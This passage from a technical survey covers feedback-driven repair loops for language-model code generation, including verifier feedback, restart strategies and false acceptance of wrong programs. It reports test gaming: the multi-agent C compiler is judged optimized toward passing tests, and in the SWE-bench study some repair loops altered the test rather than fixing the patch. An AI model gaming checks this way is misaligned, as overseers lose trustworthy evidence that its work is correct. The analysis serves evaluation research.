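In those tasks the benchmark supplied the target. Normally AutoCedar has to build the target from written requirements, with a person or a model approving each small piece. Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 cases for which they had a reference policy that captured the intended rules. AutoCedar completed 197 of them. The solver proved that every resulting policy met its target, but only 178 of the policies allowed exactly the same requests as the reference policy.

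The other 19 were wrong because their targets were wrong. In 16, a floor required the policy to allow requests that the reference denied. In two, a ceiling ruled out requests that the reference allowed, and one had both faults.

The music app shows how this can happen. AutoCedar translated "the producer may also download any track" into a condition that the user is a producer. If the musician meant only the producer of this album, the floor is too large because it includes producers of other albums. A policy that admits every producer would then pass, with a proof, while one that admits only the right producer would fail. The model would receive a repair packet with instructions to loosen the correct policy, so better feedback would make it more likely to produce the wrong one.

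AutoCedar still did much better than direct policy writing, where the same model matched the reference in 132 of the 200 cases. That difference reflects the whole method, including the construction of the target, not just the feedback. The requirements were more explicit than real ones tend to be, since a model had written them from structured specifications. With ordinary documents, a higher share of targets would probably be wrong.

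### Whether models use good feedback

Even accurate feedback helps only if the model acts on it. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes three common failures: the model ignores the feedback, breaks something that was already correct, or makes the requested change and then introduces a new error.

In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much accuracy models lose by not fully using feedback. Their models answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, with up to ten attempts at each. After a wrong answer, a second model that had the correct answer, and often a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the researchers' estimate of what fully used feedback would achieve. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the best models ended 15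 to 25 percent below that estimate.

Better feedback raised the plateau. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 percent on AIME with explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But for two versions of Claude 3.7, the researchers attributed 62.8 to 100 percent of persistent errors to the model's failure to use clear and accurate advice. The 100 percent figures come partly from AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so they cover only a handful of questions.

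Some of this friction is repetition. On a question with four options, a generator that never repeats a refuted answer must be right by its fourth attempt, even if the only feedback is "wrong". The models often returned to the same one or two options instead. Jiang and colleagues tried drawing 25 answers in each round and discarding any that had already failed. Accuracy improved but stayed below the ceiling. The procedure still submitted an old answer when all 25 were repeats, so the exclusion was not strict.

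None of these tasks involved programming, and the models date from early 2025. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that a large model responded to feedback more readily when asked to correct its answers. In tests with deliberately introduced faults, it acted on the feedback 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.9 percent for a small model. However, the large model made the right correction 86.3 percent of the time without any feedback, so the feedback accounts for only part of its success. For verified code, *AlgoVeri* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash kept improving with repeated verifier feedback, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B soon struggled.

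#### ExVerus: counterexamples need interpretation

Two further studies from 2026 suggest that the plateau depends heavily on the form of the feedback. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied proofs for Rust programs. The model could not change the program and had to write annotations, such as loop invariants, that let the verifier Verus prove it correct. An error message such as "invariant not satisfied at end of loop body" doesn't show whether the invariant is false or merely too weak.

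Verus could not provide a useful counterexample. For a short function that finds the largest number in a list, it generated a formula of 7,083 lines, and the solver returned "unknown" with a log of 3,130 lines. ExVerus therefore has the language model write a much smaller formula in terms of the program's own variables. This produced a readable counterexample, a list containing −1 twice with 0 recorded as its maximum. For invariant errors, ExVerus then inserts the values into the loop and uses Verus to check that they cause the failure.

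The next step is to decide whether the program can reach the state in the counterexample. If it can, the invariant is false and needs replacing; otherwise, the invariant is too weak and needs strengthening. ExVerus asks a model to decide which case applies, generates several repairs of the appropriate kind and, for invariant errors, keeps the one that eliminates the most confirmed counterexamples.

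| Feedback and repair method | VerusBench, mean of five models | HumanEval proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages only | 65.1% | 29.4% |
| Counterexamples added to the prompt, without validation or targeted repairs | 66.0% | 29.4% |
| Full ExVerus | 71.7% | 41.2% |

Adding counterexamples alone made almost no difference. The improvement came from checking them, using them to guide the repair and selecting among several attempts, but the experiment doesn't show how much each step contributed. The number of counterexamples mattered little. In a test with a single repair attempt, ExVerus fixed 106 of 187 proofs with ten counterexamples and 100 with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

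#### LORIS: locating the faulty step

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, went further and checked the model's reasoning. Their tool, LORIS, looks for loop invariants in C programs. When an invariant fails, the procedure is:

1. The model writes a step-by-step argument for the condition that the verifier could not prove.
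2. A separate session of the model translates each step into a logical implication.
3. An SMT solver checks the implications one by one.
4. The model receives any invalid step, with the reason, and revises the invariant.

In one example, a loop counts j up from 1 to m. The model's argument included the step that j equals m + 1 when the loop ends, but the solver found that the known facts implied only that j is greater than m. After receiving that step as feedback, the model added the missing condition that j is at most m + 1, and the proof succeeded. When the feedback was only that the invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced a good invariant with one that the verifier couldn't prove.

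With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs in at least one of five runs and succeeded in 93.1 percent of all runs. Two earlier tools that return counterexamples succeeded in about 85 percent of runs with the same model, but LORIS used about two to four times as many input tokens as they did. Those tools also combine fragments of the model's answers by symbolic methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. LORIS lost its advantage with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, succeeding in 81.9 percent of runs compared with 82.6 percent for one of the earlier tools.

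Translating the reasoning to check it introduces errors. Li and colleagues examined 108 translated steps by hand and found 18 that didn't match the original argument. A mistranslation can make the model try to fix an error that doesn't exist, but it can't cause a false acceptance, because the verifier still checks every invariant.

Some failures show the limits of local feedback. In one program, the proof depended on noticing that a branch could never run, but the model kept repairing its argument about that branch. In another, the model responded to a failed proof by weakening the invariant when it needed to add a condition. Telling the model whether to strengthen or weaken the invariant might have prevented that mistake, but LORIS doesn't do this.

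These results narrow the claim about friction without refuting it. LORIS solved nearly all of its benchmark, so a low plateau is not inevitable. But on average across five models, 27 percent of its feedback rounds brought the invariant no closer to the correct one, measured by the number of matching clauses. ExVerus left more than half of the HumanEval proofs unsolved even with its best model. Neither study estimates what perfect use of the feedback would achieve, so some of those failures may be due to difficult proofs rather than ignored feedback.

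### The C compiler built by parallel agents

In a large program, locating the fault can matter more than explaining it. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes an extended example in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Each copy, or agent, ran in an endless loop, choosing a task, working on it and merging the result into the shared code.

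The main checkers were existing compiler test suites. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and their output, because every session began with no memory of earlier ones. The test program printed only a few lines and wrote the rest to a file, with each error and its cause on a single line that the agent could search for. To save time, an agent could run a sample of 1 or 10 percent of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample from run to run, which made regressions easy to spot, and samples differed between agents, so together they covered the whole suite.

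This worked well while there were many separate failures, since each agent could take a different one. The compiler eventually passed 99 percent of the tests in most suites. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel and stalled. Compiling the kernel was a single pass-or-fail test, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the test could recompile some of them with GCC and try again. With one faulty file among 1,024, halving the set of possible files each time would find it in ten builds. Nobody had to compare the two compilers' output line by line, and each agent could now work on a bug in a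 different file.

The method assumes that a faulty file fails by itself. Some files worked individually but failed in pairs, so the agents also had to search for combinations that failed. The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families, with one exception on x86, the family used in most PCs.

Late in the project, new features frequently broke existing ones. Carlini added automatic checks that prevented new changes from breaking working code, much like the store-and-rerun procedure. The checks controlled what entered the shared code, but they didn't make the remaining problems solvable. Carlini tried hard to remove several limitations, but new features and fixes still frequently broke something else.

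The exception on x86 was a small part of the kernel that needs 16-bit code. Linux allows 32 kilobytes for this code, and the compiler's output was over 60. The failure was precise and easy to measure, but Opus could not make the code fit, so the compiler calls GCC for this part. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still unreliable. The compiler also failed to build some projects, and its code ran less efficiently than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimizations switched off.

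In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) reviewed the compiler's source code. He has long experience with compilers, and Willison (2026) associates him with LLVM, Clang and Swift. Lattner calls the result a competent textbook implementation, comparable to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, but finds design choices that suggest "optimization toward passing tests rather than building general abstractions". He doubts that the compiler will work well far beyond its test suite and says its reported bugs appear to confirm this. The review doesn't include new hidden tests, so it remains unknown how much worse the compiler performs on programs outside the suite.

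## How many rounds to run, and when to start afresh

A language model can always propose another program, so someone has to decide when to stop the loop. Many tools set the limit at three or five repairs, with no stated reason for the number. The right limit depends on how quickly, and why, the chance of success falls from round to round.

### How fast the gains shrink

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) measured what each extra repair adds. The study ran four published tools and a plain chat loop with three low-cost models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini), allowing up to ten repairs per task. The first attempt is round 1, so the third repair is round 4. The table shows how much each repair raised the number of completed tasks over the previous step, averaged over the three models.

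| Tool and task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Each of repairs 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat loop, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0–2.0% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0–0.4% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0–0.7% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0–0.1% |
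| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0–0.4% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0–0.2% |

These are relative increases, so a rise from 10 completed tasks to 20 counts as 100 percent, and rows that start low can show large percentages from small gains. Compounding the increases in each row gives a rough estimate of the total gain, of which the first four repairs account for 81 to 98 percent, depending on the tool. Each configuration ran only once, so the small differences in the later columns may be noise.

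The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter differ mainly in whether the first prompt includes the tests. When the tests were left out, the first repair raised completions almost tenfold, probably because the model had no earlier information about what the tests required. Much of the apparent benefit of a first repair can therefore come from information that the first prompt could have included.

### When a later round gains more

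Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building*, found a different pattern. They collected 268 software packages that build correctly on one processor family, x86-64 or ARM, but fail on the other. A model had three rounds to repair each package, with up to 20 tool calls per round, and a build service checked the result. GPT-5, the best of the six models, repaired more packages in the third round than in the second:

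| Packages | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from x86-64 to ARM | 60 of 163 (37%) | 19 of the remaining 103 (18%) | 24 of the remaining 84 (29%) |
| Moving from ARM to x86-64 | 12 of 105 (11%) | 5 of the remaining 93 (5%) | 14 of the remaining 88 (16%) |

GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-max also gained more in the third round in both directions, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

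A more likely explanation is that one fault can hide the next. A build stops at a missing dependency, so a compilation error appears only after the dependency is fixed, and a failing test only after the code compiles. In this benchmark, each round continues from the partly repaired package and adds a new build log. Suppose a package has three such faults and the model fixes the visible one with probability 0.7 in each round. The chance of a working build is zero in the first two rounds, 34 percent in the third and, for packages still broken, 47 percent in the fourth. A count of finished packages doesn't show the progress the model makes in the first two rounds.

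Most of Kiecker and colleagues' tasks were short functions, where a single test run exposes much of what is wrong. When their plain chat loop wrote tests for real Java projects, it gained slightly more from the fourth repair than from the third. This may be a mild case of the same effect.

Jin and colleagues credit the stronger models' reasoning, and the older GPT-4o's gains did shrink in the third round. They don't report how far each build got in each round, which would help separate the two explanations. Their benchmark ended after three rounds, so GPT-5's gains might have shrunk if it had run a little longer.

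The type of model matters in other tasks too. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, gave four models up to ten attempts at each of 32 programming problems that models had rarely solved on the first try. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over many rounds. The two models without explicit reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, often levelled off after one or two rounds. A limit of three rounds would have understated the difference between the two kinds of model.

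### Easy tasks leave first

A success curve can flatten even if no task becomes harder and the model never gets worse. Take 100 tasks. In every round, the model solves each of 50 easy tasks with probability 0.6 and each of 50 hard tasks with probability 0.05. The expected results are:

| Round | Easy tasks left at the start | Hard tasks left at the start | Tasks solved | Solve rate among tasks left |
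|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 32.5 | 32.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 47.5 | 14.4 | 21.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 45.1 | 7.1 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 42.9 | 4.1 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 40.7 | 2.8 | 6.7% |

The solve rate falls because the easy tasks drop out. It approaches 5 percent, the rate for hard tasks, and never goes below it. (The 4/δ theorem leaves out this effect, because it gives every task the same chance.)

The example also suggests a stopping rule. If an accepted program is worth ten times the cost of a round, another round is worth running only while its chance of success is above 10 percent. Here the loop should stop after round 3, because the success rate only falls and no later round would be worth running either. For the package with three hidden faults, the same rule would stop the loop before the first round, so it is better to measure progress by the number of tests passed or the build stage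 reached than by finished programs alone. The extra chance that a round gives a wrong program to pass should also count against running it.

Real tasks differ even more than those in the example. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 recorded attempts by coding agents to fix problems in software repositories. They measured how strongly the outcomes of repeated attempts at the same task agree, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means all attempts at a task end the same way. Agreement was between 0.71 and 0.82 for the four combinations of model and agent software, compared with about 0.34 for the example's first round.

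Some flattening is therefore almost inevitable. But those attempts were independent, so the figures don't show whether a model also gets worse as it keeps working on one program.

### Testing whether the history does harm

There is good reason to suspect such a decline, because the prompt fills up with failed programs and error messages, and the model may keep patching an approach that can't work. Success curves alone can't confirm this. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, seven models attempted 164 short Python problems, with up to four repairs each. Together, the models failed 229 times on the first attempt. The first repair fixed 34 percent of those failures, and the next three fixed 14, 12 and 4 percent of the programs still failing before each one. Either a mix of easy and hard problems or a model getting stuck could produce these figures.

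To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to compare different histories on the same unsolved tasks:

1. Run the loop for three rounds and keep the tasks that remain unsolved.
2. For each task, continue the conversation for one more attempt.
3. Separately, start a new conversation with only the latest program and its failing tests.
4. Separately, start a new conversation with only the original task.
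5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and compare the success rates.

If the model does best when given only the original task, the history is hurting its results. If all three ways work equally well, the difficulty of the remaining tasks is enough to explain the curve. A tie could also mean that useful feedback and a harmful history cancel out, so it helps to add a placebo in which the model sees the failed program but gets no information about the fault.

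*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) reports an experiment with such a placebo. Three small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, had up to eight retries at each of 378 short Python tasks. All the conditions started from the same failed first attempts, and the percentages are the share of tasks each model had solved by the end.

| What the retry prompt adds to the task | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
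|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the two smaller models, including the failed program in the prompt hurt more than including the test output helped. The models tended to copy the failed program. When the prompt included it, 33 to 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 percent when the prompt left it out. Verma calls this *anchoring*. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, because adding solutions to other tasks had no measurable effect.

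Showing the failed program did less harm to stronger models. Across six configurations from two model families, the harm fell from 13.8 percentage points for the weakest model to 1.9 for the strongest. Verma's explanation is that a better model's failed program is usually a better starting point.

Larger models may therefore lose little by seeing their mistakes, but newer models still differ in whether restarting helps. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) compared continuing with restarting at seven points during work on mathematical problems. Muse Spark 1.2 lost an average of 9.7 solved trials per decision by always continuing and only 0.6 by always restarting. Restarting was also better for GPT-5.5, while continuing was better for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone running a loop with a new model would do well to compare the two on a few dozen of their own tasks first.

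### Repair against new samples at equal cost

A fair evaluation compares a repair loop with independent attempts by a model, matching either the number of attempts or the number of tokens, which are the units of text that models process and providers charge for.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) found that, with a fixed budget, starting from more programs worked better than repairing a few of them many times. On 300 tasks from the APPS benchmark, having GPT-4 write ten programs and repair each one once solved 5% more tasks than drawing 20 independent samples. Having it write two programs and repair each one ten times solved 3% fewer tasks than drawing 22 independent samples.

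*How Many Tries Does It Take?* repeated the comparison in April 2026 with four models from 2024 and 2025. Each model had either five rounds of repair or five independent samples per problem.

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with samples | Tokens for repair | Tokens for samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
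| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

The weakest model did better with new samples, and the other three did at least as well with repair. This fits Verma's finding that anchoring hurts weaker models more. But repair's largest lead was six problems out of 164, and the repair runs used no random sampling while the independent attempts did. The repair prompt also matters. In a separate test, asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step about the error raised its score from 87.8 to 96.3 percent after two repairs, though part of the gain came from better first attempts in that run.

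The token totals probably overstate how many tokens new samples need. The totals for new samples are nearly the same for weak and strong models, which suggests that the experiment drew all five samples even when the first one passed, whereas the repair loop stopped at its first success. For Llama 3.3 70B, 820 samples used 231,000 tokens, or about 280 each. The repair loop used 112,000 tokens over 236 attempts, while the same number of independent samples would use about 67,000. In Verma's experiment, where every condition stopped at the first success, new samples needed the fewest output tokens for all three models.

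A loop can also combine the two methods by repairing a program a few times and then starting again. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, propose a formula for when to restart. They fit each model's results to the curve

E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)

where E(t) is the effectiveness of debugging attempt t, E₀ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness has fallen by half after ln 2 / λ attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, with λ at 0.46, this gives 1.5, which they round up to 2. At that point the loop deletes the conversation and gives the model only the original problem.

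With six attempts in total, restarting at the halfway point improved the results of seven of nine models on HumanEval. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising from 72.6 to 82.3 percent, and the other two models each solved one fewer problem. Restarting later, after an 80 percent decline, improved all nine models, but the average gain was 3.5 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for the earlier restart.

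These results support restarting more than they support the formula. Adnan and Kuhn interpret the curve as a loss of debugging ability, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces much the same shape. In the 100-task example, the solve rate falls by roughly a third in each of the first three steps. Adnan and Kuhn also calculated the restart points from the same benchmark they tested them on, and they didn't compare them with restarts at other times, so any early restart might have worked as well.

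*CP-SynC* (2026) reports a similar benefit from restarting when generating models of scheduling and other constraint problems. The system had 64 LLM calls and either kept refining one attempt or started again after every four failed refinements. With Gemini as the generator, two restarts were enough to beat the best result from refining a single attempt.

For short programs, a sensible default is to try two to four repairs and then start afresh. The loop should keep the stored counterexamples after the restart and require every new candidate to pass them. The new prompt can include these tests but omit the failed programs, so that the model has no old attempt to copy.

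### Restarts on large tasks

Starting again repeats little work when the task is a single function. In a large repository, an agent may use much of its budget finding the relevant files, and it has to find them again after a *cold restart*, which keeps nothing from the previous attempt.

Srinivasan and colleagues estimated the effect of restarting by replaying their recorded attempts. A stopping rule could end an attempt after 20,000 tokens, leaving the rest of a 75,000-token budget for another attempt at the same task. For one combination of model and agent, letting every attempt continue solved 28.7 percent of them and used an average of 68,100 tokens. Restarting the lower-scoring half solved 20.7 percent and used an average of 69,900 tokens. Continuing did better in 216 of the 224 combinations of settings they tried and tied in seven. In the remaining one, restarting gained less than 0.01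 percentage points and used more tokens.

The stopping rule failed partly because its scores did not distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Among attempts at the same task, a successful one scored higher than a failed one only about half the time, as would be expected by chance. The rule restarted attempts before they reached the final check. Restarting is much better justified after the checker has refuted a candidate.

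A restart can also drop the conversation but keep the code. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small model to flag attempts likely to fail. When it flagged one, the agent started again with the earlier edits saved as a patch it could inspect, apply or ignore. With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised the share of repository problems solved from 66.6 to 71.8 percent, while restarts without the patch reached 66.8 percent. The patch was especially useful after false alarms, when the interrupted attempt would have succeeded. Restarts without the patch failed to solve 27.5 percent of these problems, compared with 8.8 percent for restarts with it.

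Keeping the edits used 43.8 percent more tokens than running each attempt once, and cold restarts used 18.2 percent more. The study doesn't show what the model would have achieved by using those extra tokens for more independent attempts.

One way to choose between another repair and a fresh start is to compare their chances of success per token. Suppose another repair uses 10,000 tokens and works 8 percent of the time, while a fresh attempt uses 40,000 and works 20 percent of the time. If those chances stay the same, a success takes an average of 125,000 tokens with repairs and 200,000 with fresh attempts. Repair is the better choice here, even though each fresh attempt is more likely to succeed.

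### Diagnosing a stall

For every round, save the candidate, the tests it fails and a measure of progress. As long as more tests pass or the build gets further, it makes sense to continue. If progress has stopped for two or three rounds, the saved records usually narrow down the cause:

| Sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The same program comes back, or nearly the same one | The model is copying its last attempt, or its output has too little randomness | Start afresh without the old program and raise the sampling temperature |
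| Failures alternate between two tests | The prompt shows only the latest failure | Show all the stored tests and the last good candidate |
| Different programs fail the same test every round | The feedback leaves out the cause, the approach is wrong or the test is wrong | Check the test, then add detail to the feedback or ask for a different approach |
| Candidates pass either of two tests but never both | The tests may contradict each other | Work out both expected outputs by hand before running more rounds |
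| Fresh attempts also fail, on various tests and without progress | A correct program may be out of the model's reach | Use a stronger model, divide the task or report failure |

More rounds are useless when the model keeps submitting the same candidate. In Jin and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 16 of the 163 packages that failed on ARM, all in the first round. According to the logs, it typically edited files only in that round and then checked the same files again. Verma found that a small model with random sampling switched off returned the same program at every retry, so a restart without randomness may change nothing.

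Zhang and Kothari describe a problem on which DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the time limit ten times in a row. Each program passed more than 99.5 percent of the tests, so it looked almost finished, but passing the rest required a faster algorithm. The feedback was only an instruction to reduce the running time. It didn't include a slow input or identify which part of the program was slow. When a single pass-or-fail check covers a large program, as with the C compiler and the Linux kernel, splitting it into smaller checks can reveal where the fault is.

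*Contradictory tests.* A script can find two tests that give the same input and expect different outputs. If the inputs differ, someone has to check the tests against the specification to see whether they conflict. Alternating failures don't prove a contradiction, since both tests in the leap-year loop were right. A model can also pass a wrong test by treating its input as a special case, so the end of a stall doesn't prove that the tests were right.

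A few fresh, independent attempts help to show whether a loop is stuck because of its history or because the model cannot find a correct program. If one passes, the history was probably the problem. If all fail, and in different ways, the task is probably too hard for the model, but the evidence builds up slowly. Ten independent failures show with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of success is below 26 percent per attempt, and 20 failures lower that limit to 14 percent.

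## When the loop accepts a wrong program

Running the loop longer gives the generator more chances to write a correct program, but also more chances to write a wrong one that passes the tests. Extra rounds therefore produce more accepted programs without making any of them more likely to be correct. If some tasks are harder than others, programs accepted in later rounds are more likely to be wrong than those accepted earlier.

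### The limit set by false acceptance

Suppose a generator makes independent attempts at a task. Each attempt is right and passes with probability p, and is wrong but passes with probability f. Otherwise the checker rejects it and the generator tries again. For the loop to accept a right program in round 3, the first two attempts must fail, which happens with probability (1 − p − f)². Adding up the chances over K rounds gives

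P(accepts a right program) = p · (1 − (1 − p − f)ᴷ) / (p + f)

P(accepts a wrong program) = f · (1 − (1 − p − f)ᴷ) / (p + f)

The two formulas differ only in their first factor. The probability that an accepted program is right is therefore

p / (p + f)

however many attempts the loop allows. If p is 0.01 and f is 0.02, a thousand attempts make it almost certain that the loop will accept something, but two times out of three it will be wrong.

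False alarms also lower the share of accepted programs that are right, because p counts only the right programs that pass. If the tests reject half of the right programs, p falls to 0.005 and the share falls from 33 to 20 percent. With a complete checker, f is zero and false alarms only slow the loop down.

Most loops run on a mixture of tasks. Take 1,000 tasks, of which half are easy (p = 0.5) and half are hard (p = 0.01), with f at 0.02 for both. The expected results are:

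| Round | Easy tasks left at the start | Hard tasks left at the start | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 255.0 | 20.0 | 93% |
| 2 | 240 | 485 | 124.9 | 14.5 | 90% |
| 3 | 115.2 | 470.5 | 62.3 | 11.7 | 84% |
| 4 | 55.3 | 456.3 | 32.2 | 10.2 | 76% |
| 5 | 26.5 | 442.7 | 17.7 | 9.4 | 65% |

The generator and the tests are the same in every round, but the easy tasks drop out. The share of each round's accepted programs that are right therefore falls toward one third, the figure for hard tasks alone. This decline is hard to see in the total over five rounds, where 88 percent of accepted programs are right. It makes sense to record the round in which each program passed and check the late ones more carefully.

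When to stop also depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, a round is worth running only if more than half of the programs it accepts are right, even if computing is free. In this example, the loop should then stop after round 6. If a wrong program does four times as much harm, the loop should stop after round 3, and if it does ten times as much, after round 1.

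### Why more attempts don't make up for a weak model

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. It used the benchmarks' original tests as the checker and much larger sets of hidden tests to determine whether accepted programs were right. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

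Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. This limits the accuracy that repeated attempts can reach. If 80 percent of a weak model's accepted programs are right and a strong model is right 85 percent of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can't match the strong one by retrying. This was true of many of the weaker models when compared with GPT-4o.

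Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models write more fragile programs because they understand the tasks less well. They may be right, but a weaker model's accepted programs would be wrong more often even if the tests caught the same share of every model's wrong programs. If the tests let through a quarter of each model's wrong programs, a model that is right on 80 percent of its attempts will be right on 94 percent of its accepted programs. For a model that is right on 30 percent of its attempts, the figure is 63 percent.

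They also looked for the best limit on the number of attempts. A right program earned one point, the penalty for a wrong one ranged from zero to eight points, and computation carried no penalty. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When it was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. The result was less extreme for some models, including the Code Llama family, because their share of wrong programs rose slowly with the number of attempts. For these models, many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

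A simple model that divides tasks into easy and hard helps explain the low limits. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues classed 58 percent of tasks as easy. Llama solved easy tasks on 87 percent of attempts and hard ones on 13 percent. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. With these values, 84 percent of the programs accepted in round 1 are right, but only 58 percent in round 2 and 42 percent in round 3. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts.

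These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tasks are easy by current standards. A newer model would have a higher p on them, so the low limits don't apply to it. The formula still applies to tasks that are hard for the newer model, and later studies of larger programs also find many that pass but are wrong.

### Feedback can change both probabilities

The formula assumes that p and f stay the same across attempts. This is reasonable for *resampling*, in which the generator makes each attempt without information about earlier ones. Feedback changes both probabilities. It can raise p by clarifying the task, but it can also raise f by leading to a repair that fits the reported failures and little else.

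In the leap-year example, the tests cover 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. After learning that 1900 should give false, a model could write `y % 4 == 0 and y > 1900`, which passes all four tests but is wrong for 1896 and 2100. Suppose feedback raises p, the chance that an attempt is correct, from 0.05 to 0.10, and f, the chance that it is wrong but passes, from 0.02 to 0.08. The acceptance rate per attempt rises from 7 to 18 percent, but the share of accepted programs that are correct falls from 71 to 56 percent. Models also sometimes deliberately exploit weaknesses in tests.

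*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied a repair loop on 449 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. For each task, a model wrote a *patch* (a change to the existing code) and a test based on the report. If the patch failed the test, the loop could revise the patch, the test or both for up to 15 rounds. The project developers' tests served as the hidden tests.

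| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the model's test at first | 229, of which 50 wrong (21.8%) | 176, of which 58 wrong (33.0%) |
| Passed only after repair | 22, of which 14 wrong (63.6%) | 22, of which 13 wrong (59.1%) |
| Total | 251, of which 64 wrong (25.5%) | 198, of which 71 wrong (35.9%) |

In one task, a web page displayed data in Python's notation when it should have used JSON, a standard text format. The first patch failed the model's test, which used a simple piece of data. The repaired patch converted the data to JSON and passed. But some Python data has no JSON equivalent. For such data, the developers' test required the Python notation, while the patch displayed a placeholder for an empty value.

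Most of the patches gained through repair were wrong, but this doesn't prove that the feedback steered the models towards the tests. The loop repaired only patches that had failed at first, so these tasks were probably harder than average. Fresh attempts might have produced just as many wrong patches, but the experiment didn't make that comparison. Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the test and telling the model only whether its patch had passed. With Claude, this gave 18 additional passing patches, of which 13 were wrong, so hiding the test didn't clearly help.

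The real gain was also smaller than it appears in the table. Eight of Claude's repaired patches were correct, but one of those tasks already had a correct patch before the repair. On two other tasks, the loop replaced a correct patch with a wrong one, for a net gain of five correct patches. In four of the 22 successful repairs, the loop had changed the test, so the patch passed a different check from the one it had failed.

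When the loop used the developers' tests for the requested change, the share of passing patches that were wrong fell to 5.8 percent for Claude and 11.3 percent for GPT-4o. The wrong patches made the requested change but broke something else, so a repair loop needs to run the project's existing tests as well as the new ones.

### What audits of accepted patches found

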